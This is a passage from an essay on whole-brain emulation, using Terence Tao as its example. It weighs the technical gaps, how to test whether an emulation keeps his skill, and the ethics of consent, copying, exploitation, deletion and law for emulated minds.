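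The run simulated five minutes of brain time at 1/120 of normal speed, so it took ten hours. At that speed, simulating the two months in which Tao and Green proved their theorem about primes would take 20 years.

### How one wiring diagram gives different activity

In the fly equation, 100 excitatory synapses that deliver spikes together raise a resting neuron's voltage by about 4.3 millivolts, which is too little to make it fire. If the real synapses are 1.7 times as strong as the model assumes, the same wiring raises the voltage by about 7.4 millivolts and the neuron fires. Some behaviours don't depend much on such numbers, and the 2024 fly model held up after a 30% change in the strength of every synapse. But nobody knows how large the errors could be before a simulation lost a skill like Tao's.

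A simulated brain's behaviour also depends on its earlier activity. In the fly simulated by Minnick and colleagues, the cells that encode odours stayed silent if the network started with no activity. A weak odour signal switched on 67% of them, and they kept firing after the signal ended. In a living fly, any one odour activates only 5% to 10% of these cells. The researchers got close to that range by weakening one class of synapse to 15% of its original strength. A steering neuron also turned the simulated fly the wrong way when the rest of the network was quiet, because it steers by reducing activity in the legs on one side and so needs those legs to be active already.

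Different kinds of recording would supply different missing numbers. Injecting current into a living neuron reveals its threshold and how fast it leaks charge. Recording from two connected neurons at once reveals the strength of the synapses between them, and stimulating one neuron while recording many others can reveal routes that a scan misses. Observing a brain without stimulating it is often not enough, because many combinations of values can produce the same activity. A scan may still provide some of the numbers. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment that found that the size of a synapse reliably predicts its strength in one part of the mouse cortex.

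The Allen Institute reported in May 2026 that scientists think full emulations of a fruit fly and a young zebrafish could be three to eight years away. These would be the first real tests of whether such recordings are enough.

### What else a working mathematician needs

To let an emulated Tao go on learning, the team would need a rule for changing his synapses. A common one strengthens a synapse when the neuron sending the signal fires a few tens of milliseconds before the neuron receiving it, and weakens it when the order is reversed. Simple versions of this kind of learning tend to be unstable, because a stronger synapse causes more firing, which strengthens it further, so modellers add corrections. If the corrections were slightly off, the emulation might start out as good as Tao and lose his skill over a few simulated months.

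Learning also depends on slower chemical changes. After an animal tries a new food, molecular changes in its cortex last for hours, which seems to be how it connects the taste with sickness that comes much later. A model fitted to recordings a few seconds long would miss these changes. The mouse brain contains at least 500 kinds of small signalling protein, and researchers can monitor only a few of them in a living animal. Learning also requires sleep, when the brain strengthens and reorganises new memories, so an emulation that skipped sleep might soon be unable to work.

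It is less clear how much of a body a simulated Tao would need. Zanichelli and colleagues note that brains deteriorate when cut off from the senses, and that hormones from the rest of the body constantly affect mood and drive. They also note that people lose limbs or use artificial ears without losing their memories or personality. For mathematics, a rough body would probably be enough if it let him read, write, talk and draw. It should also be able to move, since Tao once described lying on the floor with his eyes closed and rolling around to understand a geometric transformation.

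He would also need new papers and people to talk to, and the simulation's speed would affect both. At the pace of the Fudan run, a one-hour phone call with a colleague would take five days. If the simulation ran much faster than real time, he would wait what felt like weeks for each reply.

### Testing whether the skill survived

One way to check an emulation is to compare its neural activity with the original brain's. A benchmark for young zebrafish tests how well a model can predict 30 seconds of activity in more than 70,000 neurons from the previous 10 seconds. This works for short periods, but even if an emulation of Tao were excellent, its activity would soon diverge from his. Comparing statistics that don't depend on the exact course of his thoughts, such as how often neurons fire and which ones tend to fire together, would make more sense.

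Linssen and Koene recommend such comparisons along with a wide range of psychological tests, including tests of working memory, planning and language. They would also test personal memories and aptitude in the person's own field. Both work for the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation and responded to Eon's announcement by calling for agreed standards of success. They assume that emulation will work, but their advice on testing doesn't depend on this.

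They define fidelity as how closely the emulation matches the person, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia. This definition suits someone who wants to emulate Tao himself. Someone who wants only his skill would not mind if the emulation chose the right strategy 97 times in 100 when Tao chose it 90 times, though by this definition it would be less faithful than one that matched his 90.

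For Tao, the hardest part is separating what he remembers from what he can still do. An emulation that could recite the proof of every theorem he had published might be unable to prove a new one. The test could have five parts:

| Task | Material | What failing only this part would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Tao's papers, and private notes he sealed before the scan | The scan lost memories but kept the skill |
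| Judgement | Pairs of strategies for unpublished problems, where others already know which one works | He can still carry out proofs but not choose a route |
| Proof | Unpublished problems within his fields | He can recognise a good idea but not develop it |
| Learning | A theory that appeared after the scan, with problems on it a month later | The rules for changing synapses are wrong |
| Choosing problems | A year of free research, which mathematicians judge without knowing whose it is | He can answer questions but not find good ones |

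The private notes matter because any AI system trained on Tao's papers could pass a recall test based on them. Only a few unpublished problems are available. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten questions from their own research, to test AI systems. They had solved the questions themselves but initially kept the answers encrypted.

The scan would kill Tao, so he couldn't sit the test alongside his emulation. Examiners could collect a set of problems beforehand and divide it at random. Tao would do one half before the scan and the emulation would do the other half afterwards, so it couldn't just remember his answers. The set would have to be large. If Tao chose the better strategy 90% of the time, the examiners would need nearly 700 choices from each of them to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 85%. This might be feasible if each choice took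 an hour, but not if each problem took a month.

The examiners would also have to rule out help. AI systems can now prove theorems that Tao could not, so neither he nor the emulation could use them during the test. The software that turned the emulation's brain activity into words should be trained on everyday conversation and then left unchanged, so that it couldn't learn to do the mathematics. Scrambling the emulation's synapses, as researchers did with the fly, would be a better check, but running a deliberately damaged copy of a person might be cruel.

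Linssen and Koene expect that becoming an emulation could change someone's personality and goals, so they suggest testing straight after the upload. That timing suits the recall and judgement tasks. But shock might cause a failure in the first week, and a fault in learning might take months to appear, so the examiners should repeat those tasks a year later with new material.

Linssen and Koene consider even a comprehensive set of tests necessary but not sufficient to show that an emulation is faithful. They are right if the claim is that the emulation is Tao, since someone else could pass every task except the one on his private notes. It is easier to establish that the emulation has his skill, because it would only have to keep doing as well as Tao, without help, on problems new to both.

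## The ethics of simulating a person for their skill

An emulation that could do Tao's mathematics would probably also ask about his children, and it would have whatever lets him feel boredom, pride or pain. The more faithful the emulation, the more reason there is to expect that it could do the mathematics and that it would be a person with his own interests. The owner of a theorem-proving program can run it all night and delete it in the morning, but doing that to an emulated Tao might amount to overworking and killing a person.

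### Whether an emulation would be someone

Philosophers disagree about whether an emulation would be conscious. Functionalists think that conscious experience depends on how the parts of a system affect each other, not on what the parts are made of. If they are right, an emulation with the same organisation as Tao's brain would have experiences like his.

Chalmers supports this view with a thought experiment. Surgeons replace Tao's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. His behaviour never changes, so he still says that the sky looks blue and his foot hurts. If the chip brain feels nothing, either his experiences vanished when the surgeons replaced one particular neuron, or they faded while he kept describing them as vivid. Chalmers finds both implausible and concludes that the experiences would remain.

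John Searle held that consciousness depends on the brain's biology, much as digestion depends on the stomach's, and a simulated stomach doesn't digest food. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to the physical connections inside a system. Its supporters think an ordinary computer has almost no consciousness, whatever program it runs, so the same emulation might be conscious on hardware built like a brain but not in a data centre. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, cites the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum's further concern that consciousness might depend on how neurons convert electrical signals into chemical ones and back. An emulation would then have to copy much finer detail than proponents of emulation expect.

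Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap for brain emulation, hopes that building a human emulation would help settle whether emulations are conscious. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he suggests asking it whether it feels conscious and whether it is in pain. The answers might not settle much, because a faithful emulation of Tao would say it was conscious simply because Tao would. Searle and Chalmers could predict that answer with equal confidence, though they disagree about whether the emulation would be conscious.

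Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, recommends assuming that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the brain it copies, unless there is good evidence that it doesn't. He argues by analogy with animals: if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, people should treat pinching an emulated mouse's tail as cruel too. Under this rule, people would give an emulated mouse virtual painkillers and an emulated Tao the same consideration they owe Tao.

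The main argument for this rule is that treating a conscious program as a tool wrongs a person, which is much worse than wasting some computing time on kindness to an unconscious one. If there were a 10% chance that emulations are conscious, and a company mistreated 1,000 of them, the expected number of victims would be 100. But if emulations are not conscious, the harm from following the rule grows with their number. A billion unconscious emulations with votes and property could take a great deal from people who certainly do have experiences. The rule is therefore easier to accept for protection from pain than for political power.

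*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues, without relying on probabilities, that if two beings deserve different treatment, some relevant difference between them must explain why. Anyone who wants to treat the emulated Tao worse than Tao must therefore name that difference. Being manufactured doesn't count, according to *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds*, which holds that how a being came to exist doesn't affect its moral status. Being made of silicon would matter if it prevented him from feeling anything, but nobody knows yet whether it does.

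### Faulty early versions

The first attempts to emulate Tao would probably go wrong. Some cells in the simulated fly kept firing after an odour was gone, and a similar fault in a human emulation might feel like a seizure or a hallucination. If a team tried 1,000 combinations of settings and ran each for one simulated hour, it would create 1,000 hours of possibly terrible experience before it had a working emulation.

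*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a fictional emulation called Emma, whose makers combine scans of thousands of volunteers. She is at first so incoherent that it is unclear whether she has any beliefs. After the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, she reaches a state like dreaming or psychosis, and she needs roughly another million to think coherently. Bradley and Saad don't offer this as a forecast, and an emulation made from one person's scan would at least start with settings that had worked together in a real brain. But Emma's case shows why usefulness is a bad test for suffering, since she may suffer for a very long time before she can do any work.

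The philosopher Thomas Metzinger objects to making such minds at all. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* quotes him comparing it to engineering infants with cognitive and emotional deficits to study them. He argues that no ethics committee would approve that, and that the first conscious machines might have similar deficits and nobody to speak for them. Metzinger has called for a ban on research aimed at artificial consciousness.

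Short of a ban, a team could reduce the risk by working on simpler animals first, leaving out the systems that produce pain, and keeping early runs very short. It would also need a plan for an emulation that was suffering and couldn't say what it wanted. Sandberg thinks its makers would have a duty to care for it and might not be entitled to switch it off. Pausing it seems the best first response, because a paused emulation feels nothing and a later team might be able to repair it. Somebody would still have to decide eventually what to do with it, since a permanent pause would amount to deletion.

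### What Tao would have to agree to

The scan would require slicing up Tao's brain, so he would have to agree to die. Sandberg compares this to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success. Patients normally hear an estimate of the risk before they consent to dangerous surgery, but nobody could give Tao a reliable one. Waiting until he was dying anyway would remove most of the objection, but by then illness or age might have damaged the ability the simulation was meant to reproduce.

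But commercial pressure would favor younger subjects. In Andy Fitch's interview *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson says that the first emulations would come from people at the peak of their careers, but demand would soon shift to younger people who can adapt. He imagines companies asking parents for permission to destructively scan their very promising children. At eight, when Clements tested him in Adelaide, Tao would have been an obvious candidate. He could not have understood what he was agreeing to, and his parents' authority over his medical care was for his benefit, not a buyer's.

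Tao would next have to agree to the copying. Someone might accept one emulation that lives with his family and refuse ten thousand that work for strangers, so permission for a scan can't count as permission for both uses. Permission is also hard to withdraw. Sandberg points out that people could copy an emulation illegally without its noticing. A careful agreement would therefore name who may hold the file, how many copies they may run, and when they must stop, though people could still ignore it.

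Hanson expects most emulations to remember agreeing to the purpose of their copying. If Tao agreed to let a copy spend a year on one problem, the copy would remember agreeing, which is better than being conscripted. But if some future scan left Tao alive, he would be agreeing to a year of labour that somebody else would perform. Even a promise about one's own labour has limits. Courts will sometimes make people pay for breaking an employment contract, but they don't normally order them to keep working.

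Finally, the copy might refuse to do mathematics. Chomanski notes that an emulation can't accept or reject its own creation. The same is true of children, and most people think it is acceptable to have them, but parents don't acquire a lifelong claim on their children's labour. Someone who creates a copy of Tao should likewise accept that it may give up mathematics, and Tao's consent before the scan should not remove the copy's right to stop.

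A right to stop would be of little use to an emulation that can't leave its host. Chomanski borrows a definition under which one party is extremely vulnerable to another if it needs something to flourish, can get it only from the other, and the other can withhold it at will. An emulation would depend on its host for computing time in this way for its whole life. Chomanski compares its maker to a man whom a genie offers a healthy child, along with a device that can change the child's personality or kill the child. Accepting seems permissible if everyone in that world reliably does what justice requires, but monstrous if everyone is a sadist. Chomanski therefore concludes that the vulnerability is mainly a problem for institutions to solve, and favours several competing institutions over a single authority. Competition would help an emulation leave a bad host, but if each new host received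 a copy of the file, every move would also create another place from which someone could steal it.

### Whether the copy would be Tao

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a machine that records a traveller's body on Earth, destroys it, and builds an exact replica on Mars. Many people would call this travel. In a second version, the machine leaves the traveller alive on Earth, where he can talk to the replica. It now seems obvious that the replica is someone else, although it is the same as the replica in the first version.

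Chalmers uses the same contrast for brain emulation. If Tao survived the scan, the emulation would be a second person, and it is hard to see how killing Tao could turn it into him. But suppose surgeons replaced 1% of his brain with an emulation each month, and he woke each time feeling like himself. It would be odd to say that he died in any particular month, and if he survives over 100 months, perhaps he could survive the same process in an hour. The first argument suggests that Tao would die, while the second suggests that he might survive. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 54% of philosophers leaned towards the view that replacing someone's brain with a digital emulation is death, and 27% towards the view that the person survives.

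Parfit concluded that identity isn't what matters. What people should care about is whether somebody in the future will have their memories, intentions and character, and the replica does. Tao might find this consoling or not. Either way, much of what people would owe the copy doesn't depend on the answer:

| Question | If the copy is Tao | If the copy is someone new |
|---|---|---|
| Did the scan kill Tao? | No | Yes |
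| May others hurt the copy? | No | No |
| May the copy stop working? | Yes, as Tao could | Yes, since he never agreed |
| Does the copy own Tao's house? | Probably | Only if Tao left it to him |
| Did the copy prove the Green–Tao theorem? | Yes, with Green | No, but he remembers doing it |

Making a second copy complicates the middle column. If both copies were Tao, they would be the same person, yet one could be asleep while the other lectured. The law would have to treat them as two people from the moment they diverged, however it treated their past.

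### Copies as workers

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) uses ordinary economics to work out what an economy of brain emulations, or "ems", would be like if people could copy brains before they could build other machines that replace human workers. Its most important result is that supply and demand push an em's wage down to little more than the cost of its electricity and hardware. Suppose a mathematician as good as Tao can earn $500,000 a year, and a copy costs $50,000 a year to run. Whoever controls the file at first makes $450,000 a year from each copy, so they keep running more. Customers buy the most valuable work first and pay less for each additional copy, until the next one would earn only about $50,000. The copies are equally skilled, so they all end up earning roughly that, because Tao's ability is no longer scarce even though it is as great as ever.

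Competition would also favour the same few people in every job. The book predicts that most ems would be copies of "the thousand humans best suited" to the work. Hanson later told Fitch that a few hundred types might supply most of the labour market, and he gave a similar figure in Horgan's *When Simulations Replace Reality*. These ems would be workaholics at the level of Olympic medallists, work for at least half their waking hours, and mostly like their jobs. Many would be "spurs", copies that split off for a task of a few hours and then end or retire. Hanson thinks spurs would see ending as a choice not to remember an afternoon, rather than as death.

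The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), asked why employers wouldn't instead copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workers who never complain. Hanson largely accepts this. He told Fitch that large organisations already reward conformity, that the trend would continue, and that ems would probably be less creative. Selecting for conformity would be an odd way to get Tao's skill, because choosing one's own problems requires some willingness to ignore what other people want. Employers might get a copy of Tao that solves the problems they assign but can't choose its own, which is the part of his ability that machines have had most trouble matching.

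Caplan also thinks Hanson makes the ems' lives sound too pleasant. In a later exchange on Econlib, he asks why their creators wouldn't motivate them with threats, such as physical hunger. In a report on Gizmodo, Hanson says that supply and demand can't determine whether ems would be slaves, but that slavery is not very profitable when wages are near subsistence, because there is little left to take. He says higher wages attracted slavers. By his reasoning, the danger of slavery would be greatest at the beginning, when only a handful of copies existed and each could earn a fortune.

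In the short story "Lena" (2021), the British writer Sam Hughes, who publishes as qntm, imagined something worse. The story is written as an encyclopedia article about the first working scan of a human brain, that of a researcher named Miguel Acevedo. He volunteers, survives the scan, and is proud of it at first. When the file spreads beyond his control, he comes to regret the scan and wants every copy deleted, but people keep running the file for decades because it is unusually cooperative. Each copy wakes up cheerful, believing that the experiment has just succeeded. The article describes, in the tone of a software manual, how long a copy will work before it flags and which instructions get the most out of it. The title refers to a 1972 *Playboy* photograph of the model Lena Forsén, which engineers used for decades to test image processing.

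"Lena" is fiction and can't show that any of this would happen, but it identifies a weakness in the argument that consent solves the problem. Acevedo consented, and his enthusiasm made the copies easier to exploit. His scan also stays fixed, so the copies understand the world less and less as it changes. An employer who always started from the same scan of Tao would have the same difficulty, because every copy would think that the newest results in mathematics were the ones Tao had read just before the scan.

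### Resetting, deletion and pay

A company might be tempted to keep restarting a copy from a saved state, because a fresh copy is never tired. Hanson suggests that people might revert depressed or lovesick emulations to an earlier version instead of treating them. If a company ran a copy of Tao for eight hours, reset it, and did this 1,000 times, it would get 8,000 hours of work from someone who remembered none of it. If those hours were miserable, forgetting them wouldn't make them harmless, just as erasing a patient's memory of an operation wouldn't excuse operating without anaesthetic.

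Resetting the copy would also damage its skill. Research takes months of failed attempts, and a mathematician who forgets each day's failures will repeat them. An employer who wanted Tao's judgement on a hundred short questions might gain from resetting the copy, but one who wanted new theorems would have to let it keep its memories. Getting work closer to Tao's real research would therefore require giving the copy a life more like a person's.

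Deletion is harder to judge because it involves harms that can usually be separated only in thought experiments. Sandberg says that death is bad partly because it may involve suffering and partly because it permanently ends someone's experience and identity. Deleting a copy that was backed up an hour earlier destroys an hour of memories, while deleting one that has lived apart for ten years destroys a person's last ten years, even if the original scan is safe. It therefore makes sense for protection to increase with the time since the last backup, although no specific number of hours separates memory loss from death.

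A company could retire a copy at low speed for very little money, which weakens cost as an excuse for deleting him. Hanson estimates that running an emulation at a thousandth of normal speed would cost about a thousandth as much. At that speed, however, the copy would experience one day while almost three years passed in the outside world. He could read mathematics but hardly take part in it. Sandberg raises the possibility that emulations should have a right to run in real time so that they can live among other people.

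Existing law has no good way to divide one person's affairs among many successors. If Tao had $1 million in savings and the law split it equally among 100 copies, each would get $10,000, and making 900 more copies would reduce each share to $1,000. But each new copy would add a vote. Sandberg also asks whether a contract or a marriage would bind every copy. Treating each copy as a new adult, with its own vote and no automatic share of the estate, would be simpler, but it would let someone create a large bloc of voters who think alike. A limit on copying might be easier to enforce than rules for sharing what the copies inherit.

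A minimum wage would also be hard to enforce. According to Gizmodo, Hanson warned that the further the minimum rose above the market wage, the more eager employers would be to use hidden copies. Inspectors would find these copies harder to count than factory workers, because a thousand might fit in a rack of computers that looks like any other.

### Copies made from records

A model trained on Tao's papers is much less likely to be someone, because its makers aim to reproduce his writing and not the brain activity behind it. Some philosophers think that advanced language models may deserve moral consideration, and Bradley and Saad include future ones in their argument. But if such a model has interests, they probably come from its general training, and learning Tao's style wouldn't give it Tao's interests. The danger to Tao himself is more certain. People might believe that he had endorsed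 a false proof, and students might ask the model for advice instead of him.

John Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed a minimal standard for digital copies of people in "The ethics of personalised digital duplicates" (2024). They consider a duplicate permissible if the person gives informed consent to its creation and continuing use, it does at least some good, people who deal with it know what it is, its makers take suitable steps against harm, and the situation doesn't call for the real person. A labelled copy of Tao that answered questions about his blog could meet these conditions, but one that wrote a reference for a student couldn't meet the last, because the reader wants Tao's own opinion of the student.

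Continuing consent is the most important requirement. Daniel Dennett cooperated with the researchers who trained a model on his work, but he died in 2024 and can no longer object to new uses of the model. To address this, an agreement could expire when the person dies, unless they had agreed to let it continue.

In 2023, Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues avoided having to get permission from strangers by training versions of GPT-3 on their own papers. Three models were each trained on one team member's papers, and a fourth on all three members' papers together. They presented the models as tools to help the same academics write and find ideas. Like the combined model, a model trained on Tao's joint papers would draw on more than one person's work. He has written with dozens of people, and the model would learn their habits too. His consent can't cover them, so a careful developer would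 either ask them or leave those papers out.

### What the law protects

American law on digital replicas has grown quickly, but it mostly protects how people look and sound. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 covers a person's name, photograph, voice and likeness. A California law that took effect in 2025 defines a digital replica as a highly realistic representation of someone's voice or visual likeness. It voids some contracts that let a replica do work the person could have done, if the contract doesn't describe the intended uses with reasonable precision and the person had no lawyer or union to negotiate it. The version of the NO FAKES Act reintroduced in Congress in 2025 also defined replicas by voice and visual likeness.

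The writing assistant Grammarly had an "Expert Review" feature that presented its suggestions as inspired by well-known writers and academics, many of whom had never agreed to take part. In March 2026 the journalist Julia Angwin sued Grammarly's owner, Superhuman, over the commercial use of her name and those of others, and the company withdrew the feature after widespread criticism. The feature didn't need to imitate anyone convincingly to cause offence. A poor imitation may even harm an expert more than a good one, because readers could blame the expert for bad advice.

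Tao would have much less protection if a company imitated his skill without using his name. The company could train a model to choose proof strategies as he does and sell it as a general mathematics assistant, and laws about names, voices and faces would not apply. Copyright covers the wording of his papers but not his methods. In 2025, two federal judges in California ruled in separate cases that training language models on books was fair use, though one did not extend this to keeping a library of pirated copies.

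Tao's students learn to approach problems as he does, and mathematics would suffer if they needed a licence to do so. That is a good reason not to give anyone ownership of a way of thinking. The case for stronger rules is better for unpublished material, such as his notebooks, emails and logs of failed attempts. A developer would need his cooperation to get these legally, so he could set conditions in specific terms of the kind the California law encourages.

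### Whether to pursue emulation

One argument against research on emulation is that partial success would be more dangerous than failure or complete success. To emulate a brain, scientists must learn how neurons process signals and how synapses change during learning. AI developers could use those discoveries long before anyone could emulate a whole person. A complete emulation of someone decent would at least begin with human values, while an AI that used only the brain's learning methods might not. Training a model to fill the gaps in a scan would increase the risk, because it could add ability without reproducing any more of the person.

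How much this matters depends on whether AI developers can still learn something valuable from the brain. AI systems proved the theorems of 2026 without a map of anyone's brain, which suggests that developers don't need one. A rough estimate from the same year is that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. That figure combines several guesses. Tao became a mathematician after reading a tiny fraction of the text used to train a language model, and the figure could be far too low if neuroscientists found out how a child learns from so few examples.

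Another argument from 2026 is that emulations would arrive too late and cost too much to compete with AI designed for the job. At $2 per chip per hour, the roughly 20,000 graphics chips needed to run one copy of Tao would cost $40,000 an hour, or about $350 million a year. If the world has the equivalent of 40 million such chips, all of them together could run only 2,000 emulations. Even if costs halved every two years, the price would take about 22 years to fall to $20 an hour, and AI systems would be getting cheaper and better in the meantime.

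This makes Hanson's economy of cheap copied workers unlikely unless progress in AI stalls. It also weakens the commercial motive for mistreating copies, since few companies would pay $40,000 an hour for a mathematician when a trained model could prove the same theorem for less. But it doesn't protect a scan that someone made for another reason and kept until computers were cheaper.

The case for continuing relies on other benefits. Models of diseased brains might help researchers find treatments, and simulated animals might eventually replace some real ones in experiments. Sandberg admits that this second argument is circular, because developing accurate simulations will probably require tests on live animals. Some people want to be emulated because they see it as a way to survive. Some also hope that emulations of trustworthy people could help supervise AI, or argue that developing emulation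 early would be safer, while slow computers still limit how many copies anyone can run. The high cost of emulation supports that last argument but makes emulations less useful as supervisors.

Bradley and Saad conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating systems like Emma until people know how to treat them properly. The Carboncopies Foundation, which wants emulation to succeed, agrees that questions about identity, moral status and responsibility need answers before the technology matures. Neither position requires stopping work on worms and flies, or on maps of human brain tissue that nobody runs as simulations, and most of the medical knowledge could come from such work. A complete scan of a particular person would pose the hardest decision, even if it were made after a natural death and with the person's full consent. Its owners could promise never to run it, but they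 would have to keep that promise and guard the file for as long as it existed.
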